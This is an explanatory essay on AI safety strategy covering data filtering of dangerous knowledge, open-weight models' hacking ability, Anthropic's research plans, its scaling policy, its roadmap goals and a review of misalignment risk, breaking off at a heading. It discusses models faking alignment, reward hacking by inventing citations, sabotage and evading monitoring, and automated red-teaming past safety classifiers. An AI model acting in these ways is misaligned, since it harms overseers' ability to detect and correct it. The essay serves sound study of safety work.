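All these measures leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, and a model without it would be safer. Shah and colleagues set the demanding standard that restoring a removed capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

Developers can try to meet this standard after training by using unlearning methods, which either train the model further or edit its internal representations. Researchers including Deeb and Roger have questioned whether these methods remove knowledge from the weights or only keep it out of the model's outputs. Partial suppression can still be useful if the model stays on the developer's servers, where outsiders have few means of recovering the suppressed knowledge, but it offers little protection for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

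The alternative is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. Developers must then sort an enormous body of text, and they will inevitably make mistakes. A related method, gradient routing, steers unwanted knowledge into one part of the network during training, and developers then delete that part. It can work even when some documents are mislabeled, and it outperformed filtering in simple tests with such documents. When Shah and colleagues reviewed the method, it was still unknown how much it would weaken a large model's general abilities.

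In 2025, Anthropic tried filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. The model's score above chance on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third, with no significant loss of useful abilities. On a test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25 per cent, this would be, for example, a fall from 40 to 35 per cent.

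In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested whether the protection from filtering would also survive retraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. Filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering may therefore protect best against an attacker who doesn't know what to look for.

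The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing its weights in autumn 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability grew unintentionally as training expanded. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each.

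The released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, and a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next, probably because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming and debugging, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Knowledge about particular pathogens is probably easier to separate from the rest of biology, so the success of *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to cybersecurity.

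### If an open-weight model offers the same help

One company's classifiers and vetting don't stop an attacker who downloads an open-weight model instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

How much this weakens the case for safeguards depends on how far open models lag behind the frontier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for the later model GLM-5.3.

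A lag of half a year can make a practical difference. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 tests of exploiting known flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, whereas the leading models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 also completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so an unprotected open model could already break into a small, badly defended network if someone gave it a way in.

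Developers of open models can test how dangerous their models could become by retraining them as an attacker might. In August 2025, OpenAI retrained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* found that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that the company already offered.

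Moonshot similarly defends its release by saying that K3.1 Pro stays behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it doesn't extend what AI can do in hacking. Maier points out that outsiders can't check this comparison, which uses Moonshot's own test. Moonshot's argument also leaves out the closed models' safeguards, which may keep an attacker from using those models' full ability. A slightly weaker open model can still give that attacker something new. Google's framework allows a similar argument, so the reasoning could become circular, with each company citing the other's models as a reason to relax.

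As the objection says, one lab's safeguards can't keep a capability from attackers permanently. They can delay attackers' access, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Shah and colleagues therefore include AI for defenders in their strategy, and their main example is the rapid repair of flaws in critical infrastructure. Labs can also help defenders by giving vetted security teams a new model first, as Google did with Gemini 4. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders too, such as teams maintaining old code that rarely gets a security review. That is plausible, but an open release gives attackers the same model on the same day.

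Half a year is long enough to find and fix many software flaws, if the software's owners act. It helps much less in biology, where nobody can send out a patch and Shah and colleagues consider defence especially difficult. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open models is therefore more valuable for biology than for hacking, and the evidence that filtering works is also stronger for biology.

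## Anthropic's research plans before 2026

Before 2026, Anthropic had no single counterpart to Google DeepMind's plan. Arb Research's yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, lists four documents as the company's public alignment agenda and calls one of them "an old vague view". Three of the four show different ways to choose research, none of which starts from a list of harms. In 2023, Anthropic planned around how hard the alignment problem might be. Eighteen months later, one of its research leads worked backward from what a developer would need to have achieved at each stage of AI capability. In January 2025, a research team asked its members which problems they thought were important and sorted the answers afterwards.

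### Planning for an unknown level of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes two dangers: AI systems might become more capable than their overseers while pursuing conflicting goals, and rapid progress might disrupt jobs, economies and the balance of power. Anthropic plans its research around three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, rather than giving each danger its own research programme.

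In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the rating using written principles. The main remaining risks would be misuse and social upheaval, so Anthropic might shift its effort towards helping policymakers with structural risks.

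In the intermediate scenario, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic's job would be to identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems and share them with other developers. At the easier end of this scenario, Anthropic could keep improving methods like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, it thought interpretability was probably the most promising approach.

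In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, or choose its values. Safety research would then serve to show that safety methods do not work, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems. If making such systems safe were nearly impossible, but not completely so, the world might halt AI progress while safety research continued.

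A pessimistic world may look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic therefore concluded that it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had enough evidence to rule it out. It chose six research directions:

- Mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse engineering a neural network into algorithms that people can understand.
- Scalable oversight, its name for amplified oversight, including debate.
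- Process-oriented learning, or rewarding a model for sound steps and not for the final result. MONA later developed a similar idea.
- Understanding generalisation, partly by tracing behaviour back to training data. This might show whether a model that acts out a deceptive AI is repeating a story it has read or has a lasting tendency to deceive.
- Testing for dangerous failure modes, by deliberately training traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm.
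- Societal impacts, including bias and economic effects.

Anthropic calls this a portfolio. It gives no formula, but the reasoning resembles an expected value calculation. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the percentage points that a project would add to the chance of a good outcome in each. The project is then worth

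p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃

Suppose work on human feedback adds 10 points in the intermediate scenario and nothing in the other two. Interpretability adds 2 points in the intermediate scenario and 6 in the pessimistic one, where its findings might help persuade the world to stop. If the three scenarios are equally likely, feedback adds an average of 3.3 points and interpretability 2.7. It makes sense to staff both, because the fiftieth researcher on a topic usually adds less than the first. But if the pessimistic scenario has a 70 per cent chance and the intermediate one 20 per cent, feedback adds an average of 2 points and interpretability 4.6.

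The right portfolio therefore depends on the probabilities, and Anthropic did not publish any.

### Objections to the 2023 document

A reader asked at the time how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was. Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability research, declined to give an official estimate but said that staff views averaged out to roughly equal weight on each, because there was little evidence either way. He called a one-third chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario.

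Olah also said that Anthropic's research was then, in some ways, more invested in the optimistic scenarios because progress there was easier. He argued that this work would also help in harder scenarios, because in many pessimistic ones, simple safety methods seem to work and then fail, and researchers cannot study that failure until they have those methods.

Other readers worried more about the company's effect on its competitors. Anthropic had argued that safety researchers need frontier models, because some problems and some safety methods appear only at large scale. In the online discussion of the document, one reader sympathised with this argument but thought Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding each other up. Another gave Anthropic credit for holding back Claude, which it had first trained in spring 2022, even though an earlier release might have brought publicity and investment. Andy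 Matuschak objected in his notes that Anthropic never discussed what incentives its founders, funders and staff had to go faster, or why other labs would pay attention to its safety research.

A later critic in the same discussion argued that a portfolio cannot cover every decision. A company can fund research on both debate and interpretability, but it cannot both train a larger model and refrain from training it. The larger model is fairly safe in an optimistic scenario but may be the danger in a pessimistic one. The critic suspected that giving the scenarios equal weight left Anthropic enough "wiggle room" to justify scaling against any objection by appealing to a different scenario. The critic would have preferred the company to stop scaling and work out how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

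This is a good objection. Olah's condition about compelling evidence partly answers it, but only if someone decides in advance which systems count as potentially catastrophic. Anthropic had promised in the 2023 document to make such commitments, and its Responsible Scaling Policy followed six months later. The policy's if-then rule set out in advance what would trigger action, which the portfolio could not do, but in 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause.

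### Working backward from stages of capability

*The Checklist* (2024) gives the personal views of Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic. He expected most colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. His plan centres on transformative AI, meaning AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research. If such AI is possible, he thinks it will probably arrive this decade.

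| Stage | Strongest models | Main goals for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Not yet transformative | Largely align the first transformative models, and prepare safeguards, tests and security for them |
| "Making the AI systems do our homework" | Roughly human level | Use AI help to solve alignment for much more capable systems, and protect model weights from the most advanced state attackers |
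| Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman | None |

Bowman left the last stage empty because he thinks a developer that has not succeeded by then is unlikely to recover from major errors. He hopes governments and other legitimate institutions will make the important decisions from that point. The first goal on his list is to stay close to the frontier of AI capabilities, subject to safety constraints. He calls this perhaps the top priority of the preparation stage.

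Bowman derives research on scalable oversight from what the developer will need in the middle stage. He expects AI systems to do much of the safety research then, so during preparation the developer has to learn how to get useful and trustworthy work from them. Bowman thinks their alignment can be imperfect, because people won't yet trust them with the highest-stakes decisions and will probably catch misbehaviour before it becomes a catastrophe. Anthropic also needs to sell its models, so the method has to be fairly cheap and general, and one that requires experts to watch everything would work only inside the company. The resulting research topic is scalable oversight for agents that do complex, open-ended tasks, where the main obstacles are reward hacking and the limits of human attention.

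Another goal is to prepare safety cases for models at ASL-4, the protection level after ASL-3. Bowman doubted that anyone could specify the right tests for such models in advance. He proposed that Anthropic keep a few draft safety cases and choose research by how likely it was to fill a gap in one of them. Suppose a draft case that a model will not sabotage code rests on two claims, that the model never did so in 10,000 tests and that it cannot tell a test from real work. If nobody has evidence for the second claim, a study of whether the model recognises tests is more useful than another 10,000 tests.

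The plan gets vaguer as it approaches the last stage. Bowman says that by the end of the middle stage, developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved either alignment or a related problem that is almost as hard. The first reader to comment pointed out that Bowman had listed no concrete research that might achieve this. The reader suggested the more modest goal of building AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough to take over the work, then delaying much more capable ones for several years. The reader also thought Bowman had scheduled the strongest security too late, because states would want to steal any model that could greatly accelerate AI research.

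Working backward can thus produce a requirement that nobody knows how to meet. Karnofsky described the same problem with Anthropic's policy, which seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog called it unlikely that researchers would understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that they would know if they had.

### Starting from problems that researchers think important

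Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists open problems that individual members of the Alignment Science team described and the team then grouped. Anthropic compares the list to a "tasting menu" for outside researchers. It includes many problems that the company would like someone to solve but has no capacity to work on, so it is a poor guide to how Anthropic spends its own money.

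| Group | Examples of what researchers could study |
|---|---|
| Evaluating capabilities | Tests that track real-world impact better than exam-style benchmarks do |
| Evaluating alignment | Whether a model hides its goals, whether its written reasoning is honest, and how its persona affects its behaviour in new situations |
| AI control | How to prevent a catastrophe even if a model tries to cause one |
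| Scalable oversight | How to train models on tasks that people cannot judge reliably |
| Adversarial robustness | How much harm an attacker could really do, and defences that adapt to attacks |
| Miscellaneous | Removing dangerous knowledge, and preventing failures among many interacting agents |

One oversight problem is that a judge can make predictable mistakes. Let R* be the reward that a perfect judge would give and R the reward that the real judge gives. A capable model can learn where R is higher than R* and produce answers that the real judge overrates. In practice, nobody can measure R* on the hardest tasks, so nobody can tell how much this happens.

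The team suggests creating the problem deliberately, on tasks where R* is known. Researchers would add systematic errors to the correct rewards and make sure the model knows about those errors. They would then train the model on the faulty rewards together with an oversight method, such as debate, and score it with the correct rewards.

For example, a test of 100 history questions might have a faulty grader that accepts any answer citing a book. A model that knows 70 of the answers can score 100 by inventing citations for the other 30, although its true score is 70. If the oversight method works, perhaps because a second AI exposes the invented books, the model should learn to admit when it doesn't know an answer. The experiment gives researchers a clear measure of success, but they can build in only the flaws they have thought of, and a real judge may have others.

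The problem of interacting agents is less developed. Suppose 500 hospitals each use an aligned AI agent to order medicines. Each agent learns that a drug may run short and orders one extra week's supply. Each order is a reasonable precaution with a negligible effect on everyone else, but together the orders empty the warehouse. In another kind of failure, an agent reports a serious problem to a second agent, which reports it to a third, but the report never reaches anyone who could fix the problem. The team proposes limiting what agents may do in particular contexts, or rewarding them for behaviour that helps the group. Researchers might also find ways to learn such rules from observation, so that the rules adapt to new kinds of failure.

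The medicine shortage is a structural risk, a kind of risk that Google DeepMind's plan does not address. Anthropic's team could include it because a problem qualified for its list if one researcher thought it was important. But the list is not in order of priority, so a funder who can afford three of the projects gets little help in choosing them.

### Whether to fund interpretability

All three documents support research into what happens inside models, but they give different reasons for funding it. In 2023, Anthropic reasoned that if its work on oversight and process-oriented learning succeeded, its models would appear aligned even in very hard tests. This could mean that alignment was easy or that the models had learned to pretend to be aligned. Anthropic thought that distinguishing the two was nearly impossible by other means and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It therefore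 made a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, and Olah confirmed that the aim was to fill gaps in its research for pessimistic scenarios.

Bowman starts from the evidence that a safety case will need. He thinks major successes in interpretability would probably provide some of the most convincing evidence, but he considers the best outcome of that research unlikely. His list therefore includes substitutes, such as stress tests by experts and measurements of how risks change as models grow. By this reasoning, interpretability deserves funding while it has a realistic chance of providing missing evidence in time, and less funding if another method provides that evidence first.

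The team wrote the 2025 recommendations for people deciding what to add to existing work. It refers these readers to the interpretability group's blog for mechanistic research and spends more space on other ways to learn what a model is thinking. For example, researchers could train a model to report its plans in a board game and check the reports against its later moves. An outside researcher who followed this advice might well leave mechanistic interpretability to Anthropic.

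The choice of reasoning matters most when results disappoint, as they did with Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders. Such a result gives someone who follows Bowman more reason to look for other evidence than it gives someone who follows the 2023 argument. The second person already expected the bet to be risky, and made it because little else could expose a model that was pretending.

The 2023 argument also depends on whether the hard scenarios are still plausible, and Anthropic's researchers have changed their views on this in different directions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) writes that current models are pretty well aligned but that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme. Like Shah, he treats success with today's models as limited evidence about later ones.

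In early 2024, Hubinger listed three ways alignment could turn out to be hard. He has since lowered his estimate of the chance that initial training alone produces a catastrophically misaligned model from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. He worries most about reinforcement learning on long tasks such as running a company, which could reward a model for gaining money and influence. He put this risk at 20–25 per cent in 2024. Developers had done too little of this training for him to learn much from the results. He still wants interpretability research, because a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test without getting better at not thinking about the test.

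In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) is more optimistic than Hubinger and thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. The two would probably weight the scenarios differently, and by the 2023 reasoning Leike should then see less need for interpretability as a safeguard against the worst case.

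## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap and its record in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic published a list of safety goals with dates as part of a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. None of the company's earlier research plans had set a deadline.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and ended the old if-then rule and the implied promise to pause. Anthropic now argues that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company stops, careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful company will no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

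Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. For models that could automate AI research, it plans to log and monitor its internal work, test the models' alignment and publish the results. It recommends that every developer also make a strong argument that neither a leading state nor a malicious employee would get significant help in causing a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

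Anthropic also changed its risk categories. It split chemical and biological weapons into known and novel kinds, and added sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons and its references to hacking, without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may no longer expect these to cause a catastrophe. Research on hacking continued anyway, and one of the new dated goals is to automate the investigation of cyberattacks.

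Anthropic would still delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically accelerate research. If no competitor was close to having such a model, Anthropic would wait until it had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. If all competitors with such models had strong protections, it would wait until its own were at least as good. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that this omits the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has worse protections.

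Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one must state the overall level of risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and discuss any safety goals the company missed. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and the public version omits too much for an outside researcher to judge it.

### Deadlines as a forcing function

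On its Frontier Safety Roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) sorts its goals into four areas:

- Security: preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models.
- Safeguards: preventing dangerous use, including by its own staff.
- Alignment: ensuring that models don't cause harm by themselves and that they follow Claude's Constitution, a document about the character and principles Anthropic wants its model to have.
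- Policy: giving governments a workable way to manage AI risks across the industry.

The main argument for publishing the goals is that a public deadline acts as a "forcing function", a pressure that makes many departments cooperate. Suppose the safety team needs records from engineers whose own target is faster training. The engineers can keep postponing the job while only the safety team wants it, but that is harder once the company has publicly set a deadline of 1 January. Anthropic says the goals are not "hard commitments", but that it will try not to lower one simply because it cannot meet it.

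By this reasoning, work that will happen anyway doesn't need a public goal. Anthropic lets many customers use its models without the company keeping their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. It finished an internal report on the problem in March and began a major project to change its practices for some future models. It decided against a public goal because other internal processes would supply enough pressure, so the roadmap doesn't list all of Anthropic's safety work.

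### Eight goals and their outcomes

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the original wording of every goal the company has finished or changed. Readers can use it with the update log to audit all eight goals from February.

| Goal | First target | Later changes | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Goals for two projects replaced it in April; one deadline moved from 15 May to 30 September | Started by 2 April; both projects "broadly" achieved |
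| Report on data retention, then decide on further goals | 1 April 2026 | None | Report finished on 29 March; no further goal |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Finished; two new goals added |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Rule on publishing updates reworded in July | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Internal red-teaming at least as good as the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished on 6 October |
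| Fully automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" in internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open |

Anthropic judged every outcome itself, but outsiders could easily check one of the dates. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered the policy proposals on 10 June, three weeks before they were due. The proposals include mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

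Four goals were due by October, and Anthropic finished three of them. Two of the three required only starting some projects and writing a report, and Anthropic had been highly confident of meeting both. It had been only moderately confident of meeting the third, a harder goal on red-teaming, but finished it almost three months early.

### The automated red-teaming test

Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find ways past its safeguards. It worried that state-sponsored attackers might be more sophisticated than anyone the bounty attracts. So it set out to build an internal method that would find weaknesses in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined.

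Its researchers built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. They used the bounties' 8 questions and 3 generations of the classifiers in Anthropic's products, which made 24 pairs of question and classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

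Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 results aren't independent, since one good technique may work on several classifiers. But even if each question counts as a single contest, a system no better than the best human would win all eight only about once in 256 attempts.

There is more doubt about what the test measured. Anthropic designed, ran and graded the test, and had not yet published the detailed account it promised. Because the test compared best results, it didn't measure the variety of weaknesses found. The system could win every pair by finding only the two most serious weaknesses, even if participants found twenty different ones. The comparison covered only the biological classifiers, although the goal also mentioned chemical weapons.

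The result also raises a concern about the classifiers, because if Anthropic can automate attacks that beat months of human effort, a well-funded attacker may be able to do the same. Six weeks after reporting the result, the company disclosed that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Better red-teaming may have helped it find this out.

### Two security prototypes

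The two security projects prepare for a future in which the world's best-resourced attackers target Anthropic. In one, engineers simulate on a small scale how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, to learn how much this would slow everyone down.

Anthropic planned to finish the first phase, a list of necessary components with rough costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May, it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on its broader security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. A deadline does little to constrain a company that moves it whenever other work looks more useful. Still, keeping people on a planning exercise while ordinary security gaps stayed open would have been worse.

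By October, engineers had run workloads in prototype environments to measure the lost productivity. They had also listed the controls Anthropic would need and begun to introduce them. They had not focused on physical security, which was part of the plan. Despite its doubts in May, Anthropic now intends to run some models in isolated environments soon.

The other project checks that a model's outputs come from the right set of weights. If an intruder replaced the model that reviews Anthropic's code with a copy that ignores one kind of flaw, the reviews would look normal, but the check would show that they came from different weights. A prototype works on live systems. While building it, engineers added digital signatures to all the internal traffic between the company and its models, and these caught one rare, harmless glitch. That is mildly encouraging, but an intruder, unlike a glitch, would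 try to avoid detection.

### The retired alignment goal

Anthropic retired its alignment goal on 19 October, eighteen days after the deadline, and did not replace it. The goal had four main parts.

- Keep the public Constitution in line with the one used in training. Anthropic reports that it did. In July it reworded the 90-day limit for publishing changes, which now runs from the deployment of a model trained on the new version and not from the internal update.
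- Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the Constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later rerun also found nothing.
- Assess models' alignment, with interpretability adding evidence that tests of behaviour can't provide. Anthropic reports that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, include such evidence.
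- Test the case for alignment thoroughly, for instance by running the assessments on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Anthropic did some of this and published the findings, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

The last part matters most, because a good result is reassuring only if the assessment would have detected a bad model. Anthropic had admitted in February that its few earlier exercises were not thorough tests.

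The data check has a similar weakness because it looked for serious violations that Claude could detect. If Claude finds none, the data may be clean, or Claude may miss the same problems as the people and models that produced the data. Training data also change from one model to the next, so a clean sample is a weak reason to stop checking.

Anthropic says it retired the goal because it wants more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment. It hasn't stopped the work. Its policy still lists alignment assessments, including adversarial tests of its auditing methods, among the measures for models that can automate research. But the work no longer has a deadline, and Anthropic itself argues that deadlines are what get difficult work done.

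### Why security and misuse goals were easier to finish

It can be obvious when a company has met a security or misuse goal. For example, red-teamers can compete against another team, and engineers can show a working prototype. But nobody has a reliable measure of alignment, as Google DeepMind's researchers also found. Anthropic's alignment goals therefore mostly cover its procedures, though a company could complete them all and still have a misaligned model.

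How Anthropic worded its goals also made a difference. It could have set a numerical target for alignment, such as having one team hide a different bad goal in each of ten models and another team identify at least eight within two weeks. Meeting that target wouldn't show that the auditors could catch a model that had become deceptive by itself, but the result would be as clear as the red-teaming test's.

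Some of the security goals are also vague. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. It has redacted parts of the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees receive the full version, so they can judge progress better than the public can.

### Automated research arrived early

Anthropic chose its deadlines anticipating AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It thought such AI was plausible as soon as early 2027 and expected to have met most of its goals by then.

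Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) gives two ways to reach this threshold for AI research. The first is for models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seem likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed would require much more than doubling a year's growth. If computing power and software efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), because one year would bring two years' growth.

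In autumn 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). At the October update, the red-teaming system, the security prototypes and the policy proposals were ready. The alignment goal was no longer in the roadmap, and automated attack investigations and full monitoring of internal development were unfinished. The monitoring is especially important at this stage because AI systems that do much of a company's research have many opportunities to interfere with it.

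### New policy goals

Anthropic added two policy goals in October. By 15 December, it plans to propose how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who would pay them and how to protect their independence. By 15 January 2027, it will either publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to, which makes this goal very easy to meet.

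Its subject is still a significant addition. Anthropic argues that automated research could speed up AI faster than governments and safety measures can follow, which makes speed itself a risk. This risk is structural, because one company could not remove it by slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called in September for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

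### What Anthropic paused in November

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal AI law and described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Anthropic announced four separate delays, which news reports described differently. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) led with a pause in releases, and Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) led with a delay in training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) combined the two.

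| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | To bring the classifiers up to the standard that more capable models need |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Initial training of the next generation | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the weights and improve alignment |
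| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training | To try out a speed limit on AI that improves AI |

The release pause has no fixed end date and lasts until Anthropic decides it has met the condition for lifting it. The pause covers only the "general release" of new frontier models, so models already on sale stay available and Anthropic could still allow limited access to new ones.

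*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident, or credible concern about one, caused the training delay. He called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are that close, Anthropic will rarely have the clear lead that would require it to delay under its own policy.

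He would like a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model helps to develop the next one, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's 14-day trial is less than a quarter as long. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others. Williams and Freund had suggested that it promise a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. It has now assigned more staff but has not promised a minimum.

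### The critics and Amodei's reply

Williams and Freund became more positive about version 3 as they studied it, partly because the roadmap made it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans were realistic. But they argued that if the problem needs collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's proposed law, which includes mandatory testing and limits on speed, is a substantial response.

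Mowshowitz was harsher and called version 3 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A model doesn't have to pass any fixed test before release, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument for safety is strong enough. He feared the company would lose the practical ability to pause. He also objected that its measures for automated research address misuse, theft and existing bad behaviour, but not the main danger, a rapid gain in capability that leaves people unable to keep control.

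The events of November partly address his criticism. Anthropic held back new models even though no fixed rule required it to, which shows that it could still pause. But because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic could also end it when it chose, and a two-week wait is a small precaution against a runaway gain in capability.

In the week that Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the company's dropped commitment to pause. A 2024 plan by Anthropic's Sam Bowman lends some support to the charge of racing, since it described staying close to the frontier as perhaps the top priority.

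Amodei replies to criticism of this kind by describing Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top". He writes that the aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and to create pressure on other companies to adopt them, not to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. He argues that a complete stop is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and the benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders could rely on that promise only if they knew what evidence would change his mind.

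Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over its competitors but also speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so spreading them doesn't justify a faster race, especially if Anthropic could spread them from second place. Amodei answers that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

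Embedded evaluators are evidence for Amodei's strategy, since Anthropic committed to them unilaterally and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. The evidence would be stronger if a competitor also held back a model because its classifiers weren't good enough.

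## An outside review of Anthropic's case on misalignment risk

Anthropic's policy requires it to state how much risk its models pose, although nobody can reliably measure alignment. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models it had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that it uses only internally. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. In October, METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that part of the report. METR thought the rating was probably right, but that the evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment.

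Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". He knows of no strict definition of these labels and would have leaned toward "medium".

### Eight claims

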